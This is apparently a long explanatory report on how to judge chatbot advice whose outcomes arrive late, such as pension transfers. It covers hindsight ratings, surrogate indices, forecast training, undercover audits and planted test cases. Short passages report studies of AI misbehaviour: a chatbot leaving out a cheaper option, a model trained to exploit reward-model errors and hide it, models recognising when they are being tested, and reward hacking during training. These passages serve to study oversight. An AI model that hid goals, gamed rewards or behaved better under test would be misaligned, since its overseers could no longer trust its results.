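### What a simulator has to know

The paper dates from January 2025, and Liang and colleagues published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. Its chatbots are far weaker than current ones, which might lie less readily or more skilfully. The consequences were also unusually simple. Participants typically finished the study in under five minutes, and the outcome was a product feature already on the shop's list. A rater who could read the list would have caught the lie before anyone bought anything. The experiment shows that raters judge better when they have the missing fact, but not whether they needed hindsight to get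 it.

A rater who sees only the outcome of her own choice may not learn about options the chatbot left out. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two, at $770 and $950. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and she bought it. It had adjustable racks, so the simulated outcome would have given her no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also trained a version in which the rater learns about every option, which they call oracle hindsight.

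For pensions, oracle hindsight would have a real advantage over waiting, which shows a worker only how the choice they made turned out in one future. A company could run both choices through the same thousand simulated futures and show the rater all the results. An early death in one of them would then be only one result in a thousand, and the worker could compare what staying and moving would have paid.

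But someone has to build the simulated futures, using assumptions about market growth, charges, scheme failures and life expectancy, and there is no authoritative source for the right values. If pension specialists supply them, any mistaken conventions they share will affect the ratings. For advice about leaving a marriage, it is hard to see what the simulator would be based on. Liang and colleagues accept that one simple query to a simulator may not be enough when causes interact over a long period, and that people with different tolerance for risk would value the same outcome differently.

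### Asking people again later

A company could instead ask its users to rate the advice again later. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension for this, BITE, which they describe in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. When a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini concerns one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or job applications, BITE asks the user to rate the answer. It then monitors her Gmail. If she opens an email, such as a hotel booking, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows her the old answer and asks whether she would still rate it the same way.

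Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how the second rating differed from the first.

| Quality | Raised | Lowered | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

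On every quality, most revisions made the answer look worse. Only the change in trust was statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.045), with no sign of an adjustment for testing five qualities. All 29 changes in clarity were in the same direction but were not statistically significant, which suggests that the test compared a handful of people rather than 71 conversations.

The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. One participant was "100%" sure of ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and repeated it to colleagues, until one of them pointed out that the policy no longer existed. Another consulted several research papers after discussing a school project and raised the answer's scores for relevance and accuracy. In both cases, the person had checked the answer against another source. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also saw revisions after people tried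 out an answer, for instance by running code a chatbot had written.

Sixty-nine percent of the recorded conversations were about homework, where a student may well find out within two days whether an answer was any good. The pension worker would not find out that quickly. An email confirming her transfer would prompt a second rating within weeks, when she would know only that the paperwork had gone through. If she had talked to her brother or a specialist in the meantime, her second rating could be a better-informed forecast than the first, but she still would not know how the transfer had turned out.

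The researchers acknowledge that an email is only a rough sign that someone has acted on advice. They also cannot tell whether later ratings were more accurate or reflected hindsight bias. Knowing that a study is under way may also make people more critical.

### Predicting outcomes that take decades

Medical researchers who cannot wait to see how long patients live often use an earlier measurement, such as tumour size, as a surrogate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one prediction of the later outcome.

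The method needs two sets of records. One comes from an experiment, in which researchers know who received the treatment and what the early measurements were, but not the final outcome. The other comes from older cases, with the early measurements and the final outcome but no record of who was treated. From the older cases, researchers estimate the surrogate index, which is the average outcome Y among people with early measurements s and background x:

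$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,]$$

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the average for treated people with the average for the rest.

Suppose older records show that each extra percentage point of salary that people save adds $600 a year to their income at 75, and each extra percentage point of yearly charges takes away $1,500. A company gives a new version of its chatbot to a random half of its users. A year later, they are saving 1 point more than the other half and paying 0.2 points more in charges. The predicted effect on income at 75 is

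1 × $600 − 0.2 × $1,500 = $300 a year

This is right only if the treatment affects the outcome entirely through the early measurements, a condition Athey and colleagues call surrogacy. Once you know someone's savings, charges and background, knowing which chatbot they used should not help you predict their income at 75. If the new version also persuades people to give up guaranteed incomes, surrogacy fails, because neither measurement records that. The index would still show a gain of $300 a year while users were losing thousands.

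The treatment must also be random, or as good as random given what researchers know about people's backgrounds. And early measurements must predict outcomes the same way in the experiment as in the older records, a condition Athey and colleagues call comparability.

They tested the method on a Californian job-training programme for people on welfare. A randomised trial in Riverside had followed 5,445 people for nine years and found that the programme raised average employment over that time by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and tried to predict them using records of 13,725 people from three other places.

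| Quarters of data | Effect so far, in points | Surrogate index, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

The effect measured over the first six quarters was almost twice the true benefit, because much of it later faded. The index came within 0.3 points of the true benefit, seven and a half years before that benefit could be measured.

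However, the index was badly wrong with one quarter of data, and the researchers knew six quarters were enough only because someone had already waited nine years for the results. Their tests found no violation of surrogacy at six quarters but a small, clear violation of comparability. When they dropped the surrogacy assumption, the data were consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a public library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies. Chatbots have existed for only a few years, so nobody could yet have checked surrogates for the effects of their advice against outcomes in old age.

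### When training breaks the surrogate

A surrogate that works in an evaluation may fail once a company trains on it. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on advertisements. When advertisements are informative, people who click are more likely to buy, so clicks predict sales. Clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so clicks stop predicting sales. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, makes this failure less likely but does not rule it out.

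Hidden causes can also make a surrogate misleading. People who are careful with money probably check their accounts often and retire with more. A chatbot that got everyone to check their accounts would improve the surrogate without making anyone richer. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how such causes lead researchers to overestimate long-term benefits. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, the surrogate improves while the long-term outcome gets worse.

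Companies that recommend videos, products and advertisements have long dealt with results that arrive late. Someone who clicks on an advertisement on Monday may not buy until Thursday, so a system that trains on Tuesday would count the click as a failure. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DMRL*, describe the usual remedies: some systems allow for the time that has passed and correct the label later, while others predict the purchase from what people do soon after the click. For advertising on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, Zhang and colleagues predict seven-day results from first-day signals. They found that the relationship between these signals and the later results varied greatly between groups of users, so a single predictor mostly reflected the largest groups. A predictor of pension outcomes could go wrong in the same way for people in poor health.

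In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Wang, Ryzner and colleagues looked for early signs that occasional users of Pinterest, an app for collecting images, would become regular users. They started with 174 measures of behaviour. Clicks seemed to be a good sign, but became a bad one when the team took into account how many images the person had seen. Saving images and exploring related ones were good signs either way. The team added rewards based on such signs to Pinterest's recommendation models, and in live tests more users came back.

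*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that asked 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, how often early results mislead. Most thought that effects rarely change direction. In 200 Netflix tests, a decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. The experts also thought that the short-run version of an outcome is often hard to beat as a predictor. They were mainly asking whether the company would make the same decision, so their view conflicts less with the job-training results than it seems to. In Riverside, the effect so far was nearly double the true one but was still in the right direction.

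The exceptions matter more for advice. When Facebook switched off some of its filters against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube showed fewer "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but overtook the comparison group's within three months. In both cases, the poor content seemed better at first than it was, which is also the worry about confident advice. Sigerson and colleagues also describe how a team can game an early measure. If people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, the team can send everyone a notification on day 7, which raises activity that day but makes it useless for predicting later activity. They conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and they mention that chatbots may face a similar problem.

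Some evidence suggests that acting on a surrogate index can work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to choose actions that would raise revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on the actual 18-month revenue. Choosing actions by revenue in the first one to six months had no detectable benefit. But companies record revenue and return visits automatically, and no company has a similar record of whether its users were well advised.

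### Learning from forecasts that resolve

Some outcomes are known quickly and beyond dispute. Since about late 2025, several groups have trained language models on questions such as whether a bill will pass by a given date. The model states a probability and is trained on what actually happens, so the training signal does not depend on anyone's opinion. *Future-as-Label* (2026) presents this as an extension of training on mathematics and code, where software can check an answer at once, to questions whose answers are known only later. It reports large gains in accuracy and calibration. A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

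*Do Your Own Research* (2026) does this without waiting, by using more than 2,100 questions that had already resolved on Polymarket, a betting site. The model could search only for information from before each question's cutoff date. In training, its forecasts were scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, so a 70% forecast gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Peer prediction uses the same rule to reward raters, with another rater's report in place of the real event.

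Training improved the model's calibration by 30% to 40% and reduced its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. On 265 test questions, this fairly small model narrowly beat all four leading models in the comparison. It scored 0.254, while Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 (lower is better).

*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that collects questions each evening about the next day, then looks up the answers 24 hours later and trains on them. Over five days, it discarded about 36% of the questions because it could not find an answer in time. Even with a one-day horizon, the training data lean towards events that are reported promptly. If the system applied the same deadline to pension advice, it would discard nearly every case.

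Forecasting and advice both require a model to weigh incomplete evidence and express its uncertainty. A well-calibrated chatbot would be less likely to recommend moving the pension "without reservations". But *Future-as-Label* deals with events that are independent of the model, whereas an adviser changes what people do. The vote on a bill takes place whatever the model forecasts, so the forecast can be scored. If the chatbot persuades the worker to move her pension, nobody will see what would have happened had she left it where it was. An adviser also has to decide what counts as a good result for this person, whereas a betting site defines the outcome in the wording of the question.

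Choosing between two options is closer to giving advice. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains a model to predict which of two research ideas will work better for a given goal. In early attempts, training on reward alone led the model to exploit the scoring and leave its reasoning incomplete, so the researchers first had it imitate examples of complete reasoning. Research ideas make good training material because people can try both and compare the results, but the worker has only one pension and cannot try both options with it.

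Forecast training might improve the simulator more than the adviser. A simulator of pensions needs probabilities for inflation, market returns and the failure of pension schemes. A company could train it to forecast these a few months ahead, then use it to produce hindsight ratings. But accuracy over months may not carry over to decades, and nobody will be able to score a forecast for 2049, when the worker turns 75, before the chatbot has to advise her.

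## The case for audits and test cases with known answers

A company can write test cases whose right answer is already clear, even though nobody can know today what the office worker's pension will be worth to her in 2049. Suppose two invented clients ask the chatbot her question word for word. One is healthy, belongs to a well-funded scheme and has no other savings for old age, so she should keep the guaranteed income. The other has a terminal illness and wants to leave money to her children, so she should take the lump sum. Neither mentions her health unless the chatbot asks. If the chatbot gives both the same recommendation, it has given one of them the wrong advice.

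Supporters of audits expect companies to keep collecting cheap ratings, because no company can afford anything better for every answer, but they want to know how far to trust those ratings. To find out, a company can plant cases with known answers, or have someone with better information examine a small sample of real cases far more closely than the rest.

| | Undercover client | File review | Planted case |
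|---|---|---|---|
| Who is under test | The adviser | The adviser | Usually the rater |
| Is the case real? | No, scripted | Yes | No, or a real one with a fault added |
| Who decides the right answer? | The script's author, beforehand | The reviewer, afterwards | The item's author, beforehand |

A file review depends on the reviewer's judgement because it has no answer key, so it can reflect habits shared across the profession. Its advantage is that it examines advice real people received.

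### Undercover clients

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors on nearly 300 visits to advisers in and around Boston. The auditors brought investment portfolios that the researchers had designed. In one, the client had bought whatever had recently gone up. Another held shares in the client's employer, so if the company went bankrupt she could lose both her job and her savings. A third was already in good order, spread widely across index funds with very low fees.

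The advisers encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed those with the low-fee portfolio towards actively managed funds, which cost more. The portfolio with the employer's shares was an easier test, because selling the shares would have helped the client and also given the adviser money to invest. The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced those that served their own interests. The researchers could grade the advice immediately because they knew what was wrong with each portfolio before the auditor's visit.

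An auditor can also grade advice without knowing the best product for a client. In 2018 and 2019, Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues sent trained men and women to all 65 local firms in Hong Kong that advise ordinary investors (*Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, 2020). The auditors said they wanted to invest for retirement. Each followed a script for acting confident or unsure, willing or unwilling to take risks, and interested in investments at home or abroad. After each visit, they reported the name of every product the adviser had recommended.

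The researchers counted advice as a failure only if it was bad for any investor, whatever their appetite for risk. Advisers failed if they recommended only individual risky securities or only local ones, because both leave the investor with risks that she could avoid by diversifying and that bring no extra return on average. The researchers did not judge advice by its later returns, because those depend too much on luck.

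Advisers recommended only individual risky securities in 38% of visits and only local ones in 39%. Securities firms, which earn most of their revenue when clients trade, recommended only individual risky securities in 41% of visits, and financial planners did so in 25%. Because the researchers had assigned the scripts at random, they could also compare how advisers treated different people. Planners gave this undiversified advice to 13.5% of the men and 36.8% of the women, a difference that no client could have discovered from her own meeting.

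The standard was deliberately low, so an adviser could pass while recommending funds with very high charges. On the other hand, an undercover client can only test a first meeting, and firms may treat established clients better.

The FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, found better advice when its undercover customers, each with a lump sum to invest, made 231 visits to six large retail banking firms. About three-quarters received good advice. In 11% of visits the adviser gave unsuitable advice, and in 15% the adviser did not gather enough information. Unlike someone who sees only the results, an auditor can fault an adviser for gathering too little information even when the recommendation happens to be right.

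### Advice that clients liked and experts did not

In a study of retirement advice published in 2012, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) used real clients instead of scripted ones, a method it called shadow shopping. Its commissioner, Kell (2012), explained in *The future of advice post FOFA* that the participants had already decided to seek advice, found their own advisers and paid the fees themselves. They then gave ASIC the written advice, details of their circumstances and their opinion of the service.

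ASIC graded 64 pieces of advice against benchmarks it developed with a 12-person group, mostly from the industry. Two were good, 37 were adequate and 25 were poor, meaning probably inappropriate for the client. Yet 86% of participants thought they had received good advice, and 81% said they trusted it a lot.

Comparing the 86% with the 3% that ASIC called good, as commentators often do, exaggerates the gap. ASIC's "adequate" advice suited the client but fell short in some other respect, so a client could reasonably call it good. It is fairer to look at the clients who received poor advice. About 55 of the 64 participants were content and nine were not. Even if all nine had received poor advice, at least 16 of the 25 people who received it must have thought it was good.

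Interviews of about an hour with each participant suggested why. According to Professional Planner's *Consumers can't tell good advice from bad* (2012), clients went by how trustworthy the adviser seemed and whether the adviser asked what sounded like the right questions. The questions are a reasonable clue. ASIC rated the advice as poor in 15 of the 16 cases where the adviser had clearly done a poor job of finding out about the client's circumstances. But clients could not easily notice what was missing from the written advice, about 44% of which did not consider how long the client's money would last.

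One client was unhappy when an adviser correctly told them that it was too early to retire and that they needed to pay off debts first. A chatbot trained on that client's rating would learn to be less frank.

### Actors in the consulting room

Medical researchers use standardised patients, people trained to present the same illness in the same way to every doctor. For *Use of standardised patients to assess quality of tuberculosis care* (2015), Das, Kwan and colleagues trained 17 healthy people in Delhi to play four cases of suspected or confirmed tuberculosis. The standardised patients made 250 visits to 100 private health-care providers, 29 of whom had a standard medical degree. The providers managed the case correctly, by India's national standards for tuberculosis care, in 21% of visits.

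The providers had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors. A later survey covered 232 of the visits, and the providers had spotted the actor in 11 of them.

The researchers also described a case of suspected tuberculosis to 69 of the providers and asked what they would do. 73% said they would order a chest X-ray or a sputum test. When an actor posed as the patient, 10% did. Many providers evidently knew the right answer but did something else in practice, perhaps because they were in a hurry or because patients dislike paying for tests. An open examination would have missed this, which is why auditors go undercover.

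### Reviewing real files

Australians can move their retirement savings out of a regulated fund and into one they run themselves, known as a self-managed superannuation fund. They gain control but take on legal duties and lose some protections. The office worker faces a similar choice, and ASIC has reviewed advice on the Australian one several times.

In a 2018 review, announced in *SMSF advice needs significant improvement*, the regulator ASIC examined 250 randomly selected client files. In 91% of them, the adviser had broken the duty to act in the client's best interests or a related rule. Many breaches were failures of process or record-keeping. In 10% of the files, the advice was likely to leave the client significantly worse off in retirement, and in 19% it had left the client's money too concentrated. Anyone quoting a failure rate from an audit therefore has to say what counted as a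 failure.

ASIC's *Review of SMSF establishment advice* (2025) covers 100 files, of which 62 failed. In 27, the regulator had significant concerns that the client would suffer. The fall in the failure rate from 91% to 62% is not evidence of progress, because this time ASIC used warning signs to pick files that looked risky. SMS Magazine's *ASIC flags poor establishment advice* (2025) reports the industry's objection that the sample was small and targeted. ASIC agrees that the files do not represent the sector. Choosing files by risk helps find bad advisers, but it is a poor way to estimate how common they are. The files came from 27 advisers, as ASIC's *Financial advice update February 2026* (2026) notes, and the 27 most worrying files came from only a few of them.

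The 2025 review also gives companies that already check their advice reason for caution. In 47 of the files, the adviser's firm had recorded a check of the advice before the client saw it. ASIC still had concerns about compliance in 33 of those files and significant concerns about harm in 13. By subtraction, it had compliance concerns about 29 of the other 53 files, a smaller share. Firms may have checked the riskier cases, so the figures don't show that checking made advice worse, but they provide no evidence that it helped.

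ASIC's latest review, published in October 2026, concerns mortgage brokers, who now arrange more than 80% of Australian home loans. Martin (2026), in *ASIC puts brokers’ higher-cost loan picks under scrutiny*, reports that brokers at seven of eight large groups passed over the cheapest loan more than a fifth of the time, according to the groups' own figures. A more expensive loan can be the right one, such as when a self-employed borrower lacks the usual proof of income, and ASIC found no apparent steering towards lenders that pay higher commissions. But in some cases the evidence for the choice was missing. ASIC commissioner Alan Kirkland wants stronger evidence when the difference in cost is larger.

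An AI company could use the same rule to choose what to audit. Software can find every conversation in which the chatbot recommended giving up a guaranteed income, and a specialist can then check each one for a reason specific to that user. The company should not wait for complaints before it audits. Mortgage brokers attract few complaints, but as Kirkland observed in The Adviser's *ASIC warns of stronger focus on mortgage brokers*, customers will not always notice misconduct.

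Auditors sometimes choose their samples badly without meaning to. A large public hospital in São Paulo audits 13% of its discharged patients' records each month for completeness. Mafra, Miraglia and colleagues (2020), in *A prospective evaluation of inter-rater agreement of routine medical records audits*, found that staff had not been picking the records at random, which made the results hard to generalise. The hospital switched to random selection, with each department represented in proportion to its discharges. Reviewers who marked the same record agreed fully on 71% of items, so the results still depended somewhat on the reviewer.

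### What a sample can rule out

Suppose a specialist audits 300 random pension answers and finds no serious error. If 1% of all the chatbot's pension answers were seriously wrong, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

A sample of 300 cases with no failures is just about enough to rule out failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after such a sample is 3 divided by the number of cases.

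| Answers audited, none faulty | Fault rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a chatbot answers a million pension questions a year, a 1% error rate means 10,000 wrong answers. Ruling out rare errors takes far more specialist time than most audits allow.

Finding out whether a problem exists at all is easier. Suppose 50 answers out of 10,000 are faulty and the company audits a random 2%. Each faulty answer has a 98% chance of escaping, so the chance of catching at least one is

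1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

To raise that to 95%, the company would have to audit 5.8% of its answers. These figures assume that the specialist recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises 70%, the 64% falls to 51%.

On average, an audit of 2% finds one of the 50 faulty answers and leaves 49 in place. Audits also influence professionals' unchecked cases, because an adviser who might lose her licence does not know which file the regulator will open. A chatbot has no licence, so an audit changes its behaviour only if the company acts on the result. In the earlier example, a reward model gave an answer 0.85 points for sounding surer than its rival. If the company could only deduct points when an audit caught a confident wrong answer, each deduction would have to exceed 42.5 points (0.85 / 0.02) to outweigh that advantage on average. Such large, rare penalties would make training erratic. Using the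 audit to repair the reward model makes more sense, but it raises the separate question of how far a few trusted checks can correct many cheap ratings.

A company can find more faults for the same money by auditing the answers most likely to be faulty. Suppose 30 of the 50 faulty answers are among the 1,000 that recommend a transfer. Spending all 200 audits on that group would uncover six faults on average instead of one. These audits would estimate the group's fault rate, which is 3%, but not the rate among the other 9,000 answers. A company that wants to find more faults and also estimate the overall rate can sample each group separately and weight the fault rates by group size. With the true rates, that gives 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.22% = 0.5%, the overall fault rate.

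### Planting cases among the ratings

Companies that hire annotators have long mixed items with known answers, often called gold questions, into the work. Suppose a company hides 20 comparisons with known answers among an annotator's tasks and requires at least 16 correct choices. Someone who clicks at random has a 0.6% chance of passing, while someone who is right 90% of the time passes about 96% of the time.

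Test cases with known answers catch careless raters, but for advice the choice of cases matters more than the pass mark. In the invented example from the start, raters who judged answers by how confident they sounded were right 62% of the time, as often as informed raters with noisy labels. Planted pairs that resembled everyday ones would therefore not separate the two groups. If the company planted only pairs in which the more confident answer was wrong, the informed raters would still score 62%, but the others would score 30%.

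A specialist can make such a pair fairly easily by taking a sound answer and making it worse, for example by leaving yearly charges out of the projected balance and deleting the stated doubts. The company then knows which version is worse, even if neither is the best possible advice. It can run the same pairs through its reward model to see which version scores higher.

Planted faults can test auditors too. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting errors in reward models, and to conceal this. Four teams who knew nothing about the hidden goal then investigated the model, and three found it. The fourth, which did not, could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data. An outside regulator who sends simulated clients to a chatbot has the same limited access.

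Answer keys also contain mistakes. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that AI developers used for years to compare language models. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) rechecked 100 questions in each of its 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contained an error, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. An annotator who loses work for disagreeing with a faulty key will learn to guess what the company wants.

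Companies can avoid depending on an answer key by having experts re-label a random sample of ordinary work, much as OpenAI's physicians did to check HealthBench's automatic grader. The experts may also be wrong, but their sample comes from real users' questions, so it can include ones nobody would have thought to plant as tests.

### Simulated clients for chatbots

Undercover visits to human advisers are slow, and the fieldwork in Hong Kong took more than a year. A company can test its own chatbot with thousands of scripted clients in an afternoon, repeat the test with every new version, and change one detail about the client at a time, as the Hong Kong researchers did with gender.

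Some testers still use people. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues at Google compared a chatbot called AMIE with 20 primary care doctors. Trained actors presented 159 medical scenarios by text chat, without knowing whether they were talking to AMIE or a doctor. Every scenario had a known diagnosis, and AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 qualities, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. The doctors were not used to treating strangers by text chat, which probably gave AMIE an advantage, but the known diagnoses meant that nobody had to rely on ratings alone.

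Having a language model play the client is cheaper, but critics have good evidence that scripted cases are too simple. For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) wrote ten medical scenarios with agreed answers. Given the full text of a scenario, three models from 2024 identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. The researchers also asked 1,298 members of the public to work through scenarios, some with the help of one of these models. People using the models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used any other source they liked. Many of those using the models left out important facts or did not take up a correct suggestion. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

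Newer models may be better at drawing out what a user forgets to mention, but a test that supplies every fact cannot measure this. Defenders of scripted cases reply that this is a fault in the script. The two pension clients at the start of this section are useful because they do not volunteer the deciding fact. Test designers can also copy the wording of real conversations, have clients misremember figures or change the subject, and run some tests with human participants to check whether the simulated clients behave like them. Even so, an audit with clear answers will contain few cases in which the two options are close, so it provides little evidence of how the chatbot handles them.

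### When the test is recognisable

The Delhi providers did far better when they knew that someone was examining them, and a chatbot could do the same. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell test material from real conversations. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. A good result is harder to trust when a model can recognise the test, although recognising it does not prove that the model behaves differently.

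Human raters can recognise planted cases too. Companies tend to reuse these cases because they are expensive to write, and Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018) that annotators who pool their information can identify the repeated items. Frequent planted faults also make people more alert than they would be in ordinary work. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find objects in pictures resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A rater's score on planted cases may therefore overstate how many real faults she catches, though expecting planted faults may also make her check everything else more carefully.

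Companies can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real users' messages and retiring each case after use. They can also sample past conversations, which contain no test for the chatbot to recognise, though the specialist who reviews them has no answer key. Companies that use both methods can check each against the other. If a chatbot asked about health in 95% of its conversations with simulated pension clients but in 40% of those with real ones, the company would know that its tests made the chatbot look better than it was, without having to judge whether any particular advice was right.

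## Does approval at the time show that advice is good?

Users' immediate ratings can help train a chatbot to give good advice only if people's approval depends on the quality of the advice. It must still depend on quality after training, which changes the chatbot in whatever way earns more approval. If people approved of good advice and disapproved of bad advice, a company could train its chatbot on ratings without using specialists, simulators or audits, though supporters of immediate ratings rarely claim that much.

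### When nobody says who was right

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice that an adviser keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how sure they were of each answer. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. Does it reach half of its day-10 size on day 5 or day 9? (It is day 9.)

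Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation and others never did. The table shows how many switched to the chatbot's answer on the fifth question.

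| Experiment | Participant's view of the fifth question | Told the right answers? | Chatbot always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Sure, and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Participants relied less on a chatbot that had misled them only if they learned the right answers. Otherwise, they relied on it about as much as on one that had been right every time (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). Trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when participants found out that the chatbot had been wrong. Even then, 61% of those who were unsure of the fifth answer accepted the answer of a chatbot that had been wrong all four previous times.

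In the third experiment, the chatbot's last answer was always wrong, so 67% of the people who had seen it prove reliable gave up a correct answer they had been sure of. Feedback helped them decide which adviser to trust, but not whether a particular answer was right.

A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with other participants acting as advisers. Everyone learned the right answers. Across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time.

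Companies train on ratings, which can differ from whether people follow the advice. Jones and colleagues also asked participants at the end how often the adviser had said something incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, where nobody learned the right answers, the average was 3.0 for the chatbot that was always right, 4.0 for the one that was right half the time and 4.0 for the one that was always wrong. So the ratings contained some information that people's behaviour did not. They distinguished the chatbot that was always right from the other two, but did not distinguish those two from each other. With feedback, the averages were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6.

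People were also better at resisting false claims when they were already sure of the correct answer, though those who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade. The researchers pooled conversations from all four experiments in which the chatbot disagreed with the participant and its record could not reveal the answer. Among participants who were 90% sure of their first answer, the chatbot was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Among those who were 50% sure, the difference was about one point. The office worker with the pension is closer to the second group, because she would be unlikely to ask a chatbot whether to move her money if she were already sure.

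These were reasoning puzzles, though, with no one's savings at stake. The students in the first three experiments earned nothing extra for being right, and the chatbot deliberately argued for wrong answers. Someone deciding about her own pension might think harder and ask someone else before acting. She would also wait much longer than five minutes for any sign that the chatbot had been wrong.

### Advice that people follow

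In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a real problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the advice and how they were doing.

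About three-quarters of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. People followed advice on serious matters nearly as readily as on small ones, and the rate stayed above 60% even for the most serious problems and the most consequential recommendations.

Discussing a problem did not make people happier than talking about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the groups were indistinguishable. People who followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better than those who did not, but the difference was just as large in the hobby group.

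Participants also rated the advice as soon as the conversation ended, and Luettgau and colleagues tested which ratings predicted whether they would follow it. Intention to follow the advice was a strong predictor, and people were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. Ratings of how safe, concrete or valuable the advice was did not detectably improve the prediction. Because the ratings were analysed together, a high opinion of the advice may still have mattered by strengthening the intention to follow it. But the analysis covered only whether people followed the advice, so it cannot show whether the ratings identified advice that helped.

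The trial is weak evidence that the advice was bad. A single conversation may do little for anyone's well-being, and good advice about paying off a debt could take a year to make someone feel better. The comparison group also used a chatbot. But the trial does show that people's willingness to act on advice, or their feeling that they benefited from it, is not good evidence that it helped them. It also shows how an immediate measure could mislead a company. If the company rewarded its chatbot for people's mood at the end of a conversation, the chatbot would earn more reward by steering them away from their problems and towards their hobbies, even though this would make no difference two weeks later.

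### Conversations that weaken users' own judgement

Ratings from an actual product are closer to what companies train on. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of them work. They looked for conversations that could weaken a user's own judgement in one of three ways: the chatbot might encourage a false belief (such as that her neighbours are plotting against her), make a moral judgement for her (such as declaring her partner "toxic"), or take over a personal decision or action (such as writing the message that ends the relationship). A language model classified the conversations so the researchers did not have to read them.

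Severe cases were rare. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common kind, encouraging a false belief, occurred in severe form in fewer than one in a thousand. Rates were higher when people talked about relationships or their health.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of risk, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations where the risk was moderate or severe. The pattern was the same across subjects, so it does not merely reflect users rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

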